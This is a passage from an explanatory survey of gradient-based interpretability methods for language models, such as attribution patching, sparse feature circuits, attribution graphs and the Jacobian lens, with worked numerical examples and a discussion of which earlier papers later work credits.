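| Naming a category, such as gems for diamonds | At 2,000 edges, averaging with the divergence gave a fully faithful circuit, and the plain method got halfway |

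On the verb task, the plain method missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential for high faithfulness.

The averaged scores correlated with real patching at above 0.8 on every task, and the plain scores always correlated less. But averaging did not consistently reduce the error of the estimates, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately than the plain method did. It was better only at ranking roughly the top 50 edges. A circuit needs those edges most, so this probably explains why averaging produced more faithful circuits.

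### Learned features as units

Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning.

The derivative with respect to a feature's activation is a directional derivative. If the metric's gradient at a layer is $(3, -2)$ and a feature adds the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$, the derivative is $1.8 - 1.6 = 0.2$. If the feature's activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, attribution patching estimates an effect of $-5 \times 0.2 = -1$. The calculation resembles TCAV's, except that the autoencoder finds the direction without labelled examples of a concept.

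Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from such features. For the effect that feature $i$ has on the metric through a later feature $j$, the first-order estimate is

$$(f'_i - f_i)\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial f_i}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}$$

where $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are the activations of feature $i$ on the two prompts. The middle factor is an entry of the Jacobian between the two sets of features. It includes only the direct connection, with the features in between held fixed. Attention and normalisation can respond to the change, so the estimate is accurate only if the model is nearly linear over the distance between the prompts.

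Marks and colleagues used the circuits to correct a classifier that relied on irrelevant information. A person picked out the features unrelated to the task, and removing them improved the classifier's performance on new data. Marks and colleagues also used a form of integrated gradients, but blended the outputs of components instead of the input embeddings. According to Hanna and colleagues, this is slower and produces circuits of similar quality.

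#### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic made the connections between features exactly linear. They replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using sparse features. Then they froze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt being studied.

With these frozen, a signal from one feature to the next passes only through weighted sums and divisions by constants. The only remaining nonlinearity is in the receiving feature, after it sums its inputs. Each edge is therefore the sending feature's activation times a fixed number, and the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from a bias.

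Suppose feature A has an activation of 4. A frozen head passes A's signal on with an attention weight of 0.5, the divisor is 2, and the remaining weights multiply to 3. The edge from A to feature C is $4 \times 0.5 \times 3 / 2 = 3$. If feature B adds $-1$ and there is no bias, C has a pre-activation of 2. Removing A lowers this to $-1$, which switches C off if it uses a ReLU.

The attribution graph includes error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, so it matches the original model's output on that prompt. The original model may still compute that output differently. For example, removing a feature might also change where a head attends, which the graph can't predict because it holds attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model to test whether the effects matched the graph.

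#### Training for a sparse Jacobian

Ordinary sparse autoencoders keep the number of active features small, but any active feature at an MLP layer's input may affect every active feature at its output. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one autoencoder on the layer's input and another on its output, with a penalty on the Jacobian between their features. If each autoencoder allows $k$ active features per token, at most $k^2$ entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero. For $k = 32$, that is 1,024 entries regardless of dictionary size, which makes the Jacobian feasible to compute.

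The contractive autoencoder of 2011 penalised the sum of squared entries, whereas this method penalises the sum of absolute values. The rows $(2, 0)$ and $(\sqrt{2}, \sqrt{2})$ have the same sum of squares, 4, but their absolute values add up to 2 and 2.83. The newer penalty therefore favours a few strong connections over many weak ones.

On several GPT-2-style models, the method greatly reduced the number of active connections while preserving the model's performance about as well as ordinary autoencoders do. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, so *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that training produces some of this sparsity. A near-zero Jacobian entry shows only that a small change has little effect, so a saturated connection could look absent.

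### Tracing a prediction back to words

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, returned to the question that saliency maps ask, which is how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Let $J_t$ be the Jacobian of the final hidden state $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. The token's influence is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|$$

where the vector $v$ selects an aspect of the prediction. One backward pass from $v^\top y$, with $v$ held constant, gives the influence of every token in the prompt.

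Suppose $v = (1, 0)$. A token whose Jacobian has rows $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(2, 1)$ has an influence of 0.22, and one whose Jacobian has rows $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 0)$ has an influence of 1. The first token can change the hidden state more, but mostly in a direction perpendicular to $v$.

Liu and colleagues choose $v$ in three ways. Semantic Scope uses the unembedding row of a chosen word, so it measures what that word's score is sensitive to. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the predicted probabilities most. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, because the length of $y$ controls how confident the prediction is. The Jacobian lens uses the same row as Semantic Scope, but with a Jacobian averaged over many prompts.

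In one example, Semantic Scope traced a small Llama model's score for "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and its score for "conservative" to "the South". Liu and colleagues tested their methods more systematically by replacing the 5, 10 or 20 percent most influential tokens with zero vectors and measuring how far the correct word's log-probability fell. On two datasets and six models, their methods matched or beat integrated gradients and gradient times input. Fisher and Temperature Scope often did best, even though neither uses the correct word. But zero vectors are unusual inputs and may disrupt a language model much as grey squares disrupt an image classifier.

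### What changed from image networks

The second prompt serves as the baseline, but it is a realistic input that can differ from the first in only one detail. In the example with John and Mary, both prompts require the model to recognise English, predict a name and identify who receives the bag. Activations involved in these shared steps barely differ between the prompts, so they receive little attribution. The result therefore explains why the model produced one name rather than the other, but not why it produced a name at all.

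The direction of patching also affects which components appear important. Suppose features A and B are both present on the clean prompt and both absent on the corrupted one:

| | The answer needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A from clean into corrupted | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Patch A from corrupted into clean | Destroys the answer | No effect |

In a transformer, an attribution can be located by token position as well as by layer. When Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small, he found that information about which name was repeated was stored at the name's second mention in early layers. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Image researchers could also locate an activation within a feature map, but a convolution moves information only between neighbouring positions, while attention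 can move it between any two tokens the model allows to interact.

Researchers also check their estimates by intervention more routinely. Mozer and Smolensky compared theirs with real removals in 1988, but many saliency maps came with no such test. Attribution patching estimates the effect of an intervention, so a researcher can check the highest-ranked components by running that intervention on them. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

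Even real patching can understate a component's importance. In GPT-2 small, when a researcher removes one of the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads change their attention and partly replace it. The measured effect is then small, although the head contributed much to the output before its removal.

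## Which earlier papers later work names as its source

With zero as the replacement value, attribution patching uses the same formula as Mozer and Smolensky's 1988 gate derivative. Two groups can arrive at a formula independently, so the match doesn't show that one method came from the other. Researchers' own statements about their sources are better evidence.

| Later method | Earlier work | Idea credited to it |
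|---|---|---|
| Linear maps for relations (Hernandez and colleagues) | Paccanaro and Hinton | A matrix for each relation |
| Attribution patching (Nanda) | Activation patching | The effect that the gradient estimates |
| AtP\* (Kramár and colleagues) | Molchanov and colleagues (2016); Nanda | The first-order estimate |
| AtP\* | Syed and colleagues | Taking absolute values before averaging |
| Detached Jacobian (Golden) | Mohan and colleagues | A Jacobian that reproduces the output |
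| Detached Jacobian | Elhage and colleagues | Freezing the nonlinear parts |
| Jacobian Scopes (Liu and colleagues) | Simonyan and colleagues | The gradient of a score with respect to the input |
| Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Reading a hidden state as output words |
| Jacobian lens | Tuned lens | A linear map for each layer |
| Jacobian lens | Hernandez and colleagues | Averaging Jacobians over examples |
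| Jacobian lens | Elhage and colleagues | Linearising a transformer |

No single paper is the origin of all these methods. Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper is a source for both the Jacobian lens and the detached Jacobian. The logit lens also appears twice in the table, because Kramár and colleagues credit its author, who writes as nostalgebraist, with exploring how to compute every component's direct effect on the output. Apart from Paccanaro and Hinton's 2001 paper, the sources in the table date from 2013 or later.

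### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that its averaged Jacobian follows the same principle as the one used by Hernandez and colleagues, but measures effects on a model's whole output vocabulary instead of on the answers for a single relation.

They also write that local linearisation "has a long history", from piecewise-linear treatments of ReLU networks to gradient-based attribution. They acknowledge the older field but don't credit it with any particular part of the lens.

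Later work traces linearisation in transformers to Elhage and colleagues, who noted that attention is linear once its weights are fixed. This is fair for frozen attention, but researchers were already computing gradients inside transformers in 2019, when Brunner and colleagues computed Jacobians of BERT's hidden vectors and Michel and colleagues differentiated the loss with respect to masks on attention heads.

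Anthropic's researchers describe attribution patching, sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs as methods related to the J-lens that use a separate Jacobian for each prompt. They also adapted attribution graphs directly, using J-lens vectors as nodes instead of transcoder features. They kept the frozen attention weights and normalisation divisors, the grouping of similar nodes, and the error nodes, which represent whatever the named nodes leave out.

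For the prompt "(4+17)\*2+7=", such a graph contained nodes for 21, 42 and 49. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the model's top prediction to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, and replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7. However, the graphs are much less complete than the originals because most of the influence on the output passes through the error nodes.

The paper acknowledges two narrower influences. The researchers adopted Dar and colleagues' idea of translating a model's weights, as well as its activations, into words. For one transcoder feature, the input side gave words for water in several languages and common French words, and the output side gave "eau". They call a study by Li and colleagues (a different team from the 2015 saliency study) the closest to their approach. That study used the logit lens to find the intermediate step in a multi-step question, then changed the hidden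 state to redirect the answer.

As a method spreads, papers that use it may stop citing its earlier sources. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the J-lens to find words associated with directions in a model's hidden state. It describes the lens's averaging and unembedding matrix but cites only the J-lens paper for them. This is normal practice, since the J-lens paper lists its own sources, but a citation count would not show that the method draws on Hernandez and colleagues.

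### Attribution patching and pruning

Nanda presents attribution patching as a fast approximation to activation patching, an existing technique also known as causal tracing. The project began at Anthropic, and Nanda gives much of the credit to colleagues Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume.

Kramár, Nanda and colleagues credit the first-order estimate to Nanda's earlier work, to the Taylor criterion that Molchanov and colleagues used for pruning, and to a 2016 paper by Figurnov and colleagues on speeding up image networks by eliminating redundant convolutions. They also note that Michel and colleagues used a similar formula for pruning, and that Cao and colleagues used one in 2021 to find causally important parts of a network.

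For the intervention itself, they cite two older papers on causal mediation analysis, Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001). Causal mediation analysis studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

Kramár and colleagues do not mention Mozer and Smolensky in their discussion of related work. They cite the earlier paper by Molchanov's group but not the 2019 one, which credits Mozer with the idea of the gate. A reader who follows the references into the pruning literature can still get back to 1988 through that 2019 paper.

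Researchers may also cite a paper for one of its ideas and credit another of its ideas to someone else. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompt pairs, and they compare this step to what Syed and colleagues did in 2023. Molchanov and colleagues had already done this in 2016, averaging over images. Kramár and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the first-order estimate, so they knew of it, but they don't credit it for taking the absolute value.

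### Two origins for the exact Jacobian

Golden credits Mohan and colleagues' work on bias-free denoisers for the starting equation, in which the Jacobian times the input gives the output, and for the use of singular vectors to interpret the Jacobian. Golden also builds on a 2023 paper by Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat. It interprets the denoisers in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, as linear filters that adapt to each image. Golden links to this paper when introducing the exact Jacobian in a comment on the J-lens.

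Arcadia Science (2025) instead credits Wang and colleagues' 2016 paper on the extended data Jacobian with identifying and exploring this property. Arcadia Science also calls research on exact linear mappings "less visible" than research on approximate ones.

The two accounts are compatible. The property follows from the structure of a ReLU network without biases, so anyone who studies such networks can come across it. Wang and colleagues published first, but they mainly used gradients from many inputs to compare the complexity of networks. Mohan and colleagues interpreted the Jacobian at a single input, which is closer to what Golden does.

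Golden treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, following Mohan and colleagues' version of batch normalisation. The divisor normally is constant in a trained image network, because batch normalisation uses averages saved from training. It isn't constant in a language model, which is one reason that Golden's matrix, unlike Mohan and colleagues', is not the true derivative.

### Jacobian Scopes and saliency maps

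Liu and colleagues place their method in the saliency tradition, which they trace from Simonyan and colleagues through DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. For language models, they cite Sanyal and Ren, who adapted integrated gradients to word embeddings.

A paper can name its source and still describe it inaccurately. Liu and colleagues write that integrated gradients "eliminates path-dependence", but the method only uses one particular path, the straight line.

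The related-work section of Jacobian Scopes also omits Brunner and colleagues' hidden token attribution, a closely similar method that uses the size of a Jacobian. Jacobian Scopes mainly adds a vector that selects one aspect of the prediction.

Fisher Scope uses the leading eigenvector of a Fisher information matrix to take account of the full distribution of predicted words. Its developers say that, to their knowledge, no earlier gradient method used the full distribution. In 2017, Berardino and colleagues used the leading eigenvector of such a matrix to find the most noticeable distortion of a photograph. This doesn't contradict the claim, because they were comparing models with human vision and did not attribute predictions to inputs.

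### Equal formulas, different claims

Mozer and Smolensky's estimate and attribution patching both multiply a derivative by a change in activation, but the first uses the change to zero and the second uses the change to the clean value. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on the clean one, and the metric's derivative with respect to the activation is 2. The estimated effect of removing the unit is $(0 - 5) \times 2 = -10$. The estimated effect of patching in the clean value is $(4 - 5) \times 2 = -2$.

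The 1988 method also differs from attribution patching in that its estimate concerns a network's error over its whole training set, rather than the difference between two prompts. Its success at pruning small networks is therefore little evidence that attribution patching works on a language model. It is more useful as a warning about how the estimate fails, since saturation causes errors in both settings.

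Each J-lens vector fits the definition of distributional influence that Leino and colleagues gave in 2018, but Anthropic's researchers credit the averaging to Hernandez and colleagues. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues mention Leino's paper in their related-work sections. Specialists knew of the idea in 2018, when Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with internal influence, which is a special case of distributional influence.

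Leino and colleagues showed that a few units with a high average influence can be enough to recognise a class, whereas Anthropic's researchers claim that the directions they find represent concepts a model can report and reason with. They needed separate evidence for this, so their swapping experiments matter more than the formula.

### Why the older work gets little credit

Different purposes are only a partial explanation. Researchers prune a network to make it smaller, while interpretability researchers usually want to understand the network they already have. But Mozer and Smolensky also hoped their smaller networks would be easier to understand. And Kramár and colleagues credit pruning research despite the difference in purpose, citing three papers from that field.

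Independent rediscovery is plausible because the derivation is short. Anyone can estimate the effect of a small change by multiplying it by the derivative, which is how Nanda explains attribution patching. Several people independently invented backpropagation, which was a harder step.

Textbooks can make an idea so familiar that people stop citing its source. Bishop's 1995 textbook covered the Jacobian of a network, and Reed and Marks's 1999 book described pruning with derivatives. Software increases this effect, because people can use it to compute the derivatives without having read either book. Golden computes the detached Jacobian with a standard PyTorch function, and Nanda's estimate takes one line of code once the activations and gradients are saved.

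Software can also preserve credit. The documentation of the software library tdhook lists the papers on Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and conductance. Methods like these have names and come as ready-made functions, so their references can be included with the code. Gradient times activation is a single multiplication that a programmer can write without looking anything up. This may be part of the reason later work cites the source of integrated gradients more reliably than the source of the gate derivative.

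Researchers also carry ideas from one project to the next, which reference lists don't record. Olah, one of the colleagues Nanda credits, co-wrote the 2018 paper *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which used gradient times activation to estimate the contributions of hidden channels. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote SmoothGrad and the paper by Hernandez and colleagues, both of which average derivatives. Simoncelli worked on both denoising papers that Golden builds on, and on Berardino and colleagues' study of distortions. These overlaps make it less likely that the newer methods developed in isolation from the image research, though they don't prove that the earlier projects led to the later ones.
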